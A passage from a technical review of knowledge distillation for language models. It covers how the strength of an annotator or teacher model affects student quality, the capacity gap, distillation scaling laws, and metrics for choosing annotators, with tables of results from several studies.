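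Reward models scored the larger models' answers higher in every family except Phi-3, so the problem was not that people would like those answers less. Xu and colleagues instead blame poor compatibility between annotator and student, like giving a college textbook to primary-school pupils. Their score for choosing annotators, CAR, therefore marks an annotator down when the student's loss on its answers is high. If they are right, a larger student should cope better with a larger annotator. In a further test with Llama-3.1-8B as the student, Gemma-2-27b did move slightly ahead of Gemma-2-9b as an annotator (25.0 to 24.0), but Llama-3.1-405B still trailed the 70B model (16.3 to 17.9).

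GPT-4's poor result, 5.72, came from a second set of 100,000 instructions, some of them written by people, with Minitron as the only student. Qwen2.5-72B was the best annotator on that set with 16.15, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 8.91. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's short answers caused its low score, but length is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-4's student still came last on AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected win rate, with 6.6% against 9.5% for the next worst.

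### Long reasoning traces and small students

These benchmarks contain mostly general requests, and Xu and colleagues did not extensively test mathematics or complex reasoning. In those fields, annotators usually supply a *reasoning trace*, the steps a model writes before its final answer. A stronger annotator's trace may be much longer and harder to follow. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether small students can learn from such traces.

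The experiments used the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, to fine-tune ten students that had already been trained to follow instructions. One comparison varied the length of the traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size, wrote long ones in which it checks and revises its own work. The other varied the annotator's size, using Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

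| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B annotator | 3B annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
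| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. The evidence on annotator size is weaker. Only the three smallest students did better with the 3B annotator, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B the difference was 0.8 points. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by at least half a point.

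Li and colleagues suggest that small students know too little of the subject to follow a strong annotator. In support, they found that long traces hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics less than the general model of the same size. They also found that the tokens whose rankings changed most during training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But", so at least part of what the students learned was the style of careful reasoning.

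One remedy is to mix one hard example with every four easy ones. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 when trained on a mix of long and short traces, compared with 40.3 for long traces alone and 43.4 for short ones. Mixing data from the large and small annotators gave 45.8, about six points more than data from either alone.

### Students that got worse with training

Li and colleagues compared their students only with one another. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiment on the six Qwen students with the original code and data, and also tested each student before training. Training had made the student worse in most cases.

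The students were already good at mathematics, and the better annotator for a small student may have been the one whose text did less damage. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not know what caused the damage. The students may have forgotten some of what they knew, or the annotators' solutions may have been worse than the data the students' developers had used. The students' performance fell least when training made fewer updates to their parameters, which suggests that training was moving them away from a good starting point.

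The number of updates also explains much of the success of mixing. Li and colleagues used batches ten times as large when training on mixed data, so the student made a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the 72B annotator's data alone with the same larger batches, it did at least as well as with the mixture. They did not repeat this for the 3-billion-parameter students, where mixing may still have some benefit of its own.

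They also object that, for each comparison, Li and colleagues kept only the training questions that both annotators had answered correctly. This makes sense for an experiment on the quality of reasoning, because both students see the same questions and only correct answers. But a developer would keep every correct answer, and a stronger annotator provides more of them, including answers to questions that the weaker one cannot solve. Keeping only the shared questions removes that advantage.

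Finally, some of Li and colleagues' students were larger than their annotators. For example, a 32-billion-parameter student learned from a 3-billion-parameter annotator, although distillation is usually meant to train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Part of the evidence that large students do better with large annotators comes from such pairs.

### Fifteen tasks where the student has something to learn

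For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose tasks where training was likely to help. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles such as working out a date, closing a sequence of brackets or following a series of swaps. They kept the 15 tasks on which the annotators outscored the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points on average. None of the mathematics benchmarks had a gap this large.

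One pair of annotators were Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters. The other pair were the two 32-billion-parameter models that Li and colleagues used, which differed in the length of their traces. Each annotator's data included every training question it had solved. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Kajitsuka and colleagues found a capacity gap in 8 of 11 tasks when they compared annotator sizes, but in only 2 of 10 when they compared trace lengths. They counted a gap as present if the weaker annotator was better for the smallest students and its lead shrank or reversed as students grew. Both comparisons exclude tasks where training lowered any student's score.

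They conclude that the capacity gap does not consistently dominate. For annotator size, this seems too weak a conclusion, since the gap appeared in most of the usable tasks. The average scores over all 15 tasks show how much the gap mattered. The scores before training cover each task's full set of questions, while the other scores cover only the test questions.

| Student | Before training | 14B annotator | 72B annotator | Short traces | Long traces |
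|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

The 14B annotator was 4.4 points better for the smallest student, and the 72B annotator was about 2 points better for the other three. This is close to what Li and colleagues found for annotator size. For all four students, the choice of annotator mattered much less than whether they were trained at all.

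Contrary to Li and colleagues' results, long traces were slightly better for every student, even the smallest. This may be because the puzzles don't require very long traces. Students of the long-trace annotator wrote about 340 to 450 tokens per answer on average, and students of the short-trace annotator wrote about 235 to 300. Long traces can still be a disadvantage when a developer limits answer length. With a limit of 512 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 81.0 after training on short traces and 78.7 after training on long ones.

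Students did clearly better with the stronger annotator when the two annotators differed greatly in ability. The 14B annotator could solve 32% of the bracket puzzles, so it supplied 49 training examples, while the 72B annotator could solve 61% and supplied 90. The 1.5B student scored 14% when trained on the 14B annotator's examples and 49% when trained on the 72B annotator's. Of the two 32B annotators, the reasoning model was weaker at the bracket puzzles, and its students did worse at every size. It was much stronger at sorting words alphabetically, and its students did better at every size on that task.

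Most of this advantage came from the number of examples. When Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only shared questions, the average difference between the 14B and 72B annotators' students on the bracket puzzles fell from 18.5 points to 3.25. Over all 15 tasks, this filter removed 244 of the 72B annotator's examples and 85 of the 14B annotator's. It also reversed which annotator's students did better on average. Before filtering, the four students averaged 67.95 with the 72B annotator and 67.49 with the 14B annotator, but after filtering they averaged 64.34 and 65.70.

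Kajitsuka and colleagues also used Gemma-2-9b and Gemma-2-27b as annotators, a pair in which Xu and colleagues had found the smaller model better. On four of five tasks, students of every size did at least as well when trained on the 27B model's answers as on the 9B model's. Both findings can be right, because Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only correct answers to puzzles, while Xu and colleagues trained on unchecked answers to general requests.

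Most of these results come from a single training run, and each task has only about 100 test questions. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks three times, and the conclusions about those tasks held. On the bracket puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 13.0% with the 14B annotator and 49.7% with the 72B one, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. But none of the four tasks had shown a capacity gap, so the count of 8 out of 11 still rests on single runs.

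### When annotators are almost equally strong

The puzzle results suggest that when one annotator is much more capable than another, it usually trains the better student. Comparisons of more recent reasoning models cover cases where the difference in capability is small.

*OpenThoughts* (2025) compared three models as possible annotators for a large open dataset: DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, QwQ-32B, and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Each annotated 31,600 questions for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. When the questions were about mathematics, the student averaged 44.2 over eight benchmarks with QwQ, 41.6 with R1 and 30.6 with Phi-4. When they were about code, it averaged 44.2, 42.3 and 29.0 respectively.

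R1 was barely stronger than QwQ, though OpenThoughts presents the result as a weaker annotator beating a stronger one. R1 averaged 65.3 and QwQ 64.2 over twelve benchmarks (the eight used for the students and four more), and R1's lead came mainly from science. QwQ matched or slightly beat R1 on the three mathematics benchmarks, so its success as an annotator for mathematics is not very surprising.

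Phi-4 is the more surprising case. It solved 76% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the same share as R1. Yet the student trained on its mathematics answers scored 49.0 on the mathematics benchmarks, while R1's student scored 64.8. On code, Phi-4's student scored 0.5, probably because it learned to leave out the tags that mark where code begins. Phi-4 often omits these tags, and the test software counts untagged code as wrong.

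*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with eleven reasoning models as annotators and five base models as students. Each annotator solved 5,000 mathematics problems three times, producing three training sets. The researchers trained every student separately on each set and averaged the results for each annotator. Training on QwQ's solutions again gave better results than training on R1's, for four of the five students.

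Nine of the annotators scored between 82 and 92 on the mathematics benchmarks themselves. Comparing every pair of these nine for each student gives 180 comparisons. The higher-scoring annotator produced the better student in 84 of them and tied in three, which is no better than chance. The other two annotators, Phi-4 and Magistral-Small, scored only 73 and 71, and the nine stronger annotators produced the better student in 76 of 90 comparisons with them. Phi-4 accounts for 45 of those 76 wins because it produced the worst result for every student, so the pattern depends heavily on one unusual annotator.

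The annotator's score also mattered more for larger students. Its rank correlation with the student's score, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was 0.49 for the 14-billion-parameter student and about zero for the 3-billion-parameter one. This fits the idea that small students benefit less from a stronger annotator, although the correlation did not fall steadily as students got smaller.

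The style of the annotator's text could explain some of the remaining differences. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88, but its students did worse than those of almost every other annotator. Yang and colleagues think its reasoning patterns were unfamiliar to the students. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B was a better annotator than GPT-OSS-120B for all five students.

However, a student can do worse when its annotator keeps its reasoning short. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved problems equally well, one of which had learned to reason concisely. The student was trained with reinforcement learning guided by the annotator's preferences among tokens, rather than with SFT. It reached 58.96% accuracy with the ordinary version and 56.88% with the concise one, perhaps because a small student needs steps that a stronger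 model can leave out.

### Not always better, but not usually worse

The evidence suggests that a stronger annotator does not always train a better student. Gemma-2-27b did worse as an annotator than Gemma-2-9b, by more than chance would readily explain. Among reasoning models of similar strength, the annotator's own score did not predict how well the student did. Such cases are common enough that a developer choosing between two good annotators should train a trial student on each.

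A stronger annotator does not usually train a worse student. Xu and colleagues' largest Qwen2.5 model was the best annotator in its family for four of the five students, and in the puzzles the 72B annotator was better on average for every student but the smallest. The case for a weaker annotator is strongest for students of about 1 billion parameters or fewer, but even these can do better with a stronger one. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tested students with fewer than a billion parameters, which learned to write summaries from one of two annotators of the same size. The annotator that reasoned before writing scored 88.6 on a checklist, and the other scored 68.8. Their students scored 75.1 and 56.9, so the students kept nearly all of the annotators' 20-point difference. The weaker annotator's student did no better than the same model without training.

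## How student quality changes as the teacher improves

Two annotators' answers can differ in length, style, format and correctness, so it is hard to tell which difference made one student better than another. Researchers can avoid most of these differences by giving the teacher and student the same real documents and having the teacher supply token probabilities instead of text. They can raise the teacher's quality in small steps, using models from one family trained at many sizes and on different amounts of text, and measure the effect on the student.

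Developers also build models this way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes distillation as increasingly common in the pretraining of the strongest small models.

### The mixed loss

During pretraining, a student can learn from the document and from the teacher at the same time. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

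$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} q(v\mid x_{<t})\log\frac{q(v\mid x_{<t})}{p(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $p$ is the student's distribution, $q$ the teacher's, and $T$ the number of tokens in the document. The language-modelling loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, falls as the student assigns more probability to the actual next token. The distillation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions, which is zero when they match at every position. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, which is ordinary pretraining, to 1, where the student learns only from the teacher.

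Suppose a web page wrongly continues "The capital of Tanzania is" with "Dar es Salaam", and each city's name is one token. The teacher gives Dodoma a probability of 0.85 and Dar es Salaam 0.10. If the teacher's weight $\alpha$ is 0.6, the student minimises its loss by giving Dar es Salaam $0.4 + 0.6\times0.10 = 0.46$ and Dodoma $0.6\times0.85 = 0.51$, so it favours the correct answer despite the page's mistake. When the page is correct, a poor teacher can pull the student towards a wrong answer in the same way, which is a reason to give such a teacher a lower weight.

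### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and fitted a formula for the student's loss to 697 results:

$$L_S = L_T + F_1 F_2 F_3$$

$$F_1 = L_T^{-c_0}, \qquad F_2 = \bigl(1+r^{1/f_1}\bigr)^{-c_1 f_1} \;\text{ with }\; r = \frac{L_T}{d_1\widetilde{L}_S}, \qquad F_3 = \bigl(A' N_S^{-\alpha'}+B' D_S^{-\beta'}\bigr)^{\gamma'}$$

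$L_S$ is the student's loss on held-out text, and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, excluding the tables that represent its vocabulary, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The ratio $r$ compares $L_T$ with $\widetilde{L}_S$. The remaining symbols are fitted constants, and $\alpha'$ is unrelated to the mixing weight $\alpha$.

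In the formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall, which is the product of three factors. $F_3$ shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. $F_1$ and $F_2$ make the shortfall grow as the teacher improves. The formula omits the teacher's size and training data because Busbridge and colleagues found that these affected the student only through the teacher's loss. The shortfall is always positive, so the formula cannot describe students that beat their teachers, as some did in the experiments.

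A student with 198 million parameters that trains on 128 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.48 without a teacher. With a teacher whose loss is 2.25, the fitted constants make the three factors 0.127, 0.476 and 3.35. Adding their product, 0.20, to the teacher's loss gives a predicted student loss of 2.45. The table also includes a weaker and a stronger teacher. The teacher sizes are those of models that would have roughly these losses after training on 20 tokens per parameter.

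| Teacher's size | Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 546M | 2.50 | 0.03 | 2.53 |
| 1.82B | 2.25 | 0.20 | 2.45 |
| 7.75B | 2.00 | 0.47 | 2.47 |

The student copies the weakest teacher almost perfectly but ends up worse than it would have been with no teacher. Moving to the middle teacher lowers the teacher's loss by 0.25 and widens the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's by only 0.17, so the student improves. Moving to the strongest teacher lowers the teacher's loss by the same amount but widens the gap by 0.27, so the student gets slightly worse.

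The best teacher for this student has a loss of about 2.2. For a student with 1.82 billion parameters and the same amount of training, the law predicts that the best teacher has a loss of about 1.9, so larger students can use better teachers. Teachers also help more when training is short. If the small student trains on only 4 billion tokens, the strongest teacher in the table lowers its loss from 2.79 to 2.54, a much larger gain than any teacher gives it after 128 billion. With enough text, ordinary training works as well as training with even the best-chosen teacher.

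The law's predictions are usually within about 1% of the measured losses. The rise from 2.45 to 2.47 is smaller than that, so the law alone is not enough to show that the strongest teacher harms the student. But Busbridge and colleagues also saw such reversals in their training runs.

### Earlier work on the capacity gap

Researchers first noticed this reversal, called the capacity gap, in image classifiers. Busbridge and colleagues describe two early remedies. Cho and Hariharan stopped the teacher's training early, and Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a model of intermediate size on the teacher's outputs, then used it to teach the student.

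In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. They derived this ratio from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, then tested it by distilling three LLaMA2 models into 3-billion-parameter students. The student scored 8.1% on arithmetic word problems with the 7B teacher, 5.3% with the 13B and 3.6% with the 70B. Adding a 5B model between the 7B teacher and the student lowered the student's score on all six benchmarks.

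However, these comparisons changed the student's starting point as well as the teacher. Zhang and colleagues made each student by *pruning* its teacher, deleting the parameters that seem to matter least. A 3B student pruned from a 70B model has lost about 96% of the original parameters, compared with less than 60% for one pruned from a 7B model. The largest teacher's student may therefore have done worse because it started in worse condition.

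Busbridge and colleagues consider the rule a special case of their own law. Parameter count can substitute for a teacher's loss when every teacher trains on an amount of text suited to its size, but a small teacher trained for longer can have the same loss as a large one.

### Why a better teacher can be harder to learn from

The divergence between teacher and student grew whenever the teacher improved. The student had the most trouble matching the teacher where the teacher was most confident. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that a better teacher's distribution is harder to model, and that this difficulty eventually cancels the benefit. This conclusion describes the problem more than its cause, because the divergence also grew while better teachers were still producing better students.

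They suggest a cause using a much simpler model, in which the truth is a sum of components and a model may be able to represent only some of them. Suppose there are 16 components, each with a true coefficient of 1, and the squares of a model's coefficients can add up to at most 4. A teacher that can represent four components gets all four right. A student limited to the same four components copies them exactly, and both have an error of 3.46 (the square root of 12, the number of missing components). A larger teacher represents all 16 components, but to stay within the limit it must lower every coefficient to 0.5. The teacher's error falls to 2.00, but the student's rises to 3.61 because it copies 0.5 for its four components and still lacks the other 12.

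In this example, the teacher improves by learning things the student cannot represent in place of things the student can represent. This result depends on both teachers having the same capacity limit. A large language model has more capacity than a small one, so it may be able to learn both.

Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks trained on an artificial puzzle. As the teacher grew, a medium-sized student first improved and then got worse, but only when the puzzle had both easy and hard cases. The student also got worse when a large teacher of fixed size trained on more data, so the difference in size between teacher and student is not the only cause.

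### Twenty-four teachers and one student

Lu and Liu tested whether these patterns hold outside the kind of text a student trains on. They trained teachers of four sizes on six amounts of educational web text, then paired each of the 24 teachers with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. For each pair, they tried six values of $\alpha$ and reported the best. The table shows the average relative gain on 15 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, compared with the same student trained without a teacher.

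| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10B | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | 0.9% |
| 30B | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 50B | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 80B | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 100B | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 300B | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student helped most. Of the three that were at least as large as the student, the largest helped least. The 8.0B teacher helped most after training on only 30 billion tokens. Lu and Liu conclude that a stronger teacher can be worse for the student.

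The differences are small, though. The student scored 40.1% without a teacher, so relative gains of 4.3% and 2.8% are about 1.7 and 1.1 percentage points. Lu and Liu also trained two 3.8B models without a teacher on 50 billion tokens that differed only in random seed, and these scored 42.9% and 42.2%, so chance could produce a difference as large as the one between the 1.7B and 8.0B teachers. Perplexity is less noisy. On 11 collections of text from other sources, the 8.0B teacher's perplexity benefit fell from 8.9% after 100 billion tokens to 7.2% after 300 billion. On text from the same source as the training data, it barely changed (4.2% and 4.0%). The evidence that gains level off is stronger than the evidence that they reverse.

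Teachers weaker than the student can also help. The 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised benchmark accuracy by 1.3%, but it made the student's perplexity worse on both kinds of text. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the result uses the best of six values of $\alpha$ for each kind of test. More convincingly, the 0.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens improved all three measures, as did a teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student.

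Weak teachers worked best with a low $\alpha$, often 0.2, which leaves most of the weight on the real text. Busbridge and colleagues also found that weak teachers worked better with a lower $\alpha$, although for most pairs any value above 0.5 gave similar results. In Lu and Liu's experiments, learning only from the teacher was generally worse than learning from both the teacher and the real text.

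The two studies differ on whether a teacher's loss is enough to predict its effect on the student. Three of Lu and Liu's teachers had similar perplexities (10.0 to 10.3): the 8.0B model trained on 30 billion tokens, the 3.8B on 50 billion and the 1.7B on 300 billion. On text from the training source, their students improved by 3.2%, 3.0% and 3.3%, as the scaling law predicts. On text from other sources, the gains were 5.4%, 6.1% and 7.6%, rising with the number of tokens the teacher was trained on. The law therefore seems to hold for the kind of text it was fitted on, but for other text a small teacher with long training can be a better choice than its loss suggests.

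### When the teacher scores the student's own text

A teacher's probabilities can also guide a student that writes its own answers, a method called *on-policy distillation*. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) paired five Qwen2.5 teachers with five students, all with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. The teacher's probability for each token in the student's solution determined how strongly training encouraged or discouraged that token.

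For the 7B student, each larger teacher led to a higher peak score, from 72.7% with the 0.5B teacher to 81.9% with the 14B. The 0.5B student's peak score was highest with the 3B teacher, at 40.8%, and fell to 39.0% with the 7B and 37.7% with the 14B. Each result comes from a single run. From all 25 teacher-student pairs, Bao and colleagues conclude that larger teachers help only up to roughly the student's own size, although both of these students did best with a teacher larger than themselves.

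A teacher's own score again did not fully predict its student's score. Bao and colleagues stopped training a 3B teacher when it scored 66.0%, slightly above the 63.6% of a fully trained 1.5B teacher. The 7B student reached 73.8% with the 3B teacher and 77.5% with the 1.5B teacher.

The loss from too strong a teacher may also be avoidable. *SOD* (2026) reports that a 0.6B student did worse with a 14B teacher than with a 4B one under ordinary on-policy distillation. Varying the teacher's influence from step to step made the 14B teacher the better of the two.

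### From probabilities to sampled text

Most annotators supply only text, but the two kinds of training are closely related. If an annotator draws each token from its own distribution $q$, the student's average loss over many such answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\log p(y\mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\sum_t\sum_v q(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The right-hand side is the loss for learning from probabilities, measured on text the annotator wrote. A token that the annotator gives a probability of 0.10 appears in about one answer in ten, so with enough samples the student learns the same distribution. A small student may be unable to match a much better model, and this basic difficulty should therefore remain.

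The match is weaker in practice because developers often skew annotators' output toward their most likely tokens. Busbridge and colleagues tested an extreme case by training students only on the teacher's most likely token at each position. The students became overconfident about real text, and longer training made this worse. Keeping the 128 most likely tokens still raised the loss by 0.11, but giving the real next token a weight of 0.3 removed nearly all that increase.

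Weak teachers are much less useful when the student sees only their text. Bao and colleagues' 14B student reached 77.7% when the 0.5B teacher scored the student's own solutions, but scored 28.4 points lower when it trained on solutions the teacher wrote. Even one pass over the teacher's text lowered the student's score by 32 points, to near the teacher's own 39.8%. Lu and Liu's weak teachers could help because the student was also learning from real documents. With sampled text, the nearest equivalent to a low $\alpha$ is to make the teacher's text a small share of the training data, though neither study tested this.

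The scaling law's fitted numbers do not carry over to annotation. In the law, $L_T$ is the teacher's loss on web text, and an annotator trained for conversation may predict web text worse than its base model while writing much better answers. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to apply to sampled text but say this needs testing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the capacity gap may matter less with sampled text, because the student sees single tokens instead of full distributions. Kajitsuka and colleagues still found the gap in most of their puzzle tasks when they compared annotator sizes.

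The law probably understates how much a better annotator can help when annotators write text for tasks with checkable answers. In the probability experiments, every teacher labels the same documents, so a stronger teacher cannot gain an advantage by supplying more correct examples. The stronger annotators in Kajitsuka and colleagues' puzzles did gain an advantage this way.

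## Predicting which annotator suits a given student

The most reliable way to find the best annotator for a student is to train the student on every candidate's data, but the number of training runs grows quickly. Xu and colleagues trained 95 students to compare nineteen annotators on five base models. The choice is still hard with newer annotators. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compared several recent models by training a student on each one's answers to the same questions. The strongest annotator, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the test benchmark, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of the students. The best student, which scored 22.8, was trained on answers from Qwen3.8-2.4T, which itself scored 23.9.

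Several groups have therefore designed scores that a developer can compute from a sample of each annotator's answers before training a student. Most of these scores are meant to measure how compatible an annotator's text is with the student, but the groups define compatibility differently.

### Rank correlation and regret

To test a score, researchers train the students anyway and check whether the score would have put the annotators in the right order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

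$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of annotators, and $d_i$ is the difference between annotator $i$'s predicted rank and its actual rank, which is based on its student's performance. The lowest value, −1, means that the predicted order is the reverse of the actual order.

A developer mainly needs the top of the ranking to be right. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures *regret*, the student's score with the best annotator minus its score with the annotator the method picked.

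Suppose a method ranks five annotators A, B, C, D, E, and its only mistake is putting A before B. Two of the rank differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. If the student scores 60 with B and 50 with A, the regret is 10 points. If the method had swapped D and E instead, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the regret would be zero.

### Reward discounted by loss

Xu and colleagues' *Compatibility-Adjusted Reward* (CAR) combines a reward model's scores with the student's loss:

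$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average reward of the annotator's answers, $L$ is the student's average loss on them before training, and $\beta$ controls the size of the penalty. Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3. An annotator with a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.9 gets $10/3.7 = 2.70$. One with a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.7 gets $9/3.1 = 2.90$, so it ranks higher despite its lower reward.

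CAR's rank correlation with the students' results averaged 0.889 over the five students. The best reward model reached 0.871 on its own, so adjusting for compatibility added little. Most of the improvement came from one student, Qwen2.5-3B. For the other four, the average correlation rose by less than 0.01. The choice of reward model mattered much more, because the other two that Xu and colleagues tried averaged 0.80 and 0.57.

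CAR also depends on the reward model's zero point. A reward model trained on pairs of answers learns only the difference between their scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. If it scored every answer 7 points lower, the two annotators in the example would have rewards of 3 and 2, and the first would have the higher CAR, 0.81 against 0.65. If the rewards were negative, a higher loss would raise an annotator's CAR.

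### Why a low loss can mislead

Loss is a poor guide on its own. In the same test, the student's perplexity on the answers had an average rank correlation of only 0.43 with the results. One reason is that a student assigns high probability to its own errors. Suppose a student gives 54 a probability of 0.8 as the answer to 7 × 8, and gives 56 a probability of 0.1. Its loss is 0.22 on the wrong answer and 2.30 on the right one. A developer who chose annotators by low loss would favour one that makes the same mistake as the student.

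The average loss on an annotator's answers has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\log p(y\mid x)\right] = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $q$ is the annotator's distribution over answers and $p$ is the student's. The entropy $H(q)$ is low when the annotator's answers vary little, for instance because they are short and formulaic. The divergence is low when the annotator writes like the student. Neither term depends on whether the answers are correct.

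If a student annotates its own training data by sampling from its unaltered probabilities, the divergence between annotator and student is zero and the updates from different answers cancel out on average. Panigrahi and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter Llama base model annotate its own training data for GSM8K. It reached 4% accuracy, compared with about 52% when it learned from the best annotator.

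Yang and colleagues found that students were weaker when their average loss on the annotator's solutions was either very low or very high. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average loss on mathematical solutions from each of six annotators, and its score after training on each set.

| Annotator | Loss before training | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 |
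| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7 |

Their alternative, the *Rank-Surprisal Ratio* (RSR), favours tokens that have a low probability but still rank near the top of the student's options. It divides the sum of the tokens' ranks by the sum of their losses, and a lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 0.10 that ranks second has a ratio of $2/2.30 = 0.87$. A token that ranks first with a probability of 0.90 has a ratio of 9.5, because the student has little to learn from it. A token that ranks 50th with a probability of 0.001 has a ratio of 7.2, because it is too unfamiliar. Across eleven annotators, RSR's rank correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for loss. Yang and colleagues count any rank above 100 as 100, though, and lowering this cap to 50 reduced the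 correlation to 0.70.

A student can have almost the same average loss on two sets of text but benefit from training on only one of them. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text it had written without any prompt, and separately on similar text from Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen's average loss was 9.10 on its own text and 9.01 on Llama's. Training on its own text improved its reasoning, while training on Llama's left it no better or made it worse. The models wrote at a high temperature, and a loss of 9 means that a typical token had a probability of about one in 8,000, so the text was much less coherent than an annotator's normal answers. They conclude that compatibility is a relation between the source and the student, which average loss does not capture. They suggest that it depends on the direction in which a text changes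 the student's parameters, but they did not measure this.

Annotations on which a student has low loss can still teach it well. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), students learned more from Qwen3-14B's summaries than from those of GPT-5-mini or human experts, and ranking the three sources from lowest to highest student perplexity gave the same order. But the experiment did not control for the quality of the summaries, so compatibility may not explain the result.

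Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, choose the annotator with the lowest loss on only the opening tokens of its reasoning, where it usually restates the problem. This takes less compute because the annotators do not have to finish their solutions. It may also reduce the risk of rewarding shared errors, since an annotator is unlikely to have made a mathematical mistake so early. With 5,000 examples, their method matched an OpenThoughts dataset of 89,000. But it also selected questions for difficulty and variety, so it is unclear how much the choice of annotator contributed.

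### The size and spread of gradients

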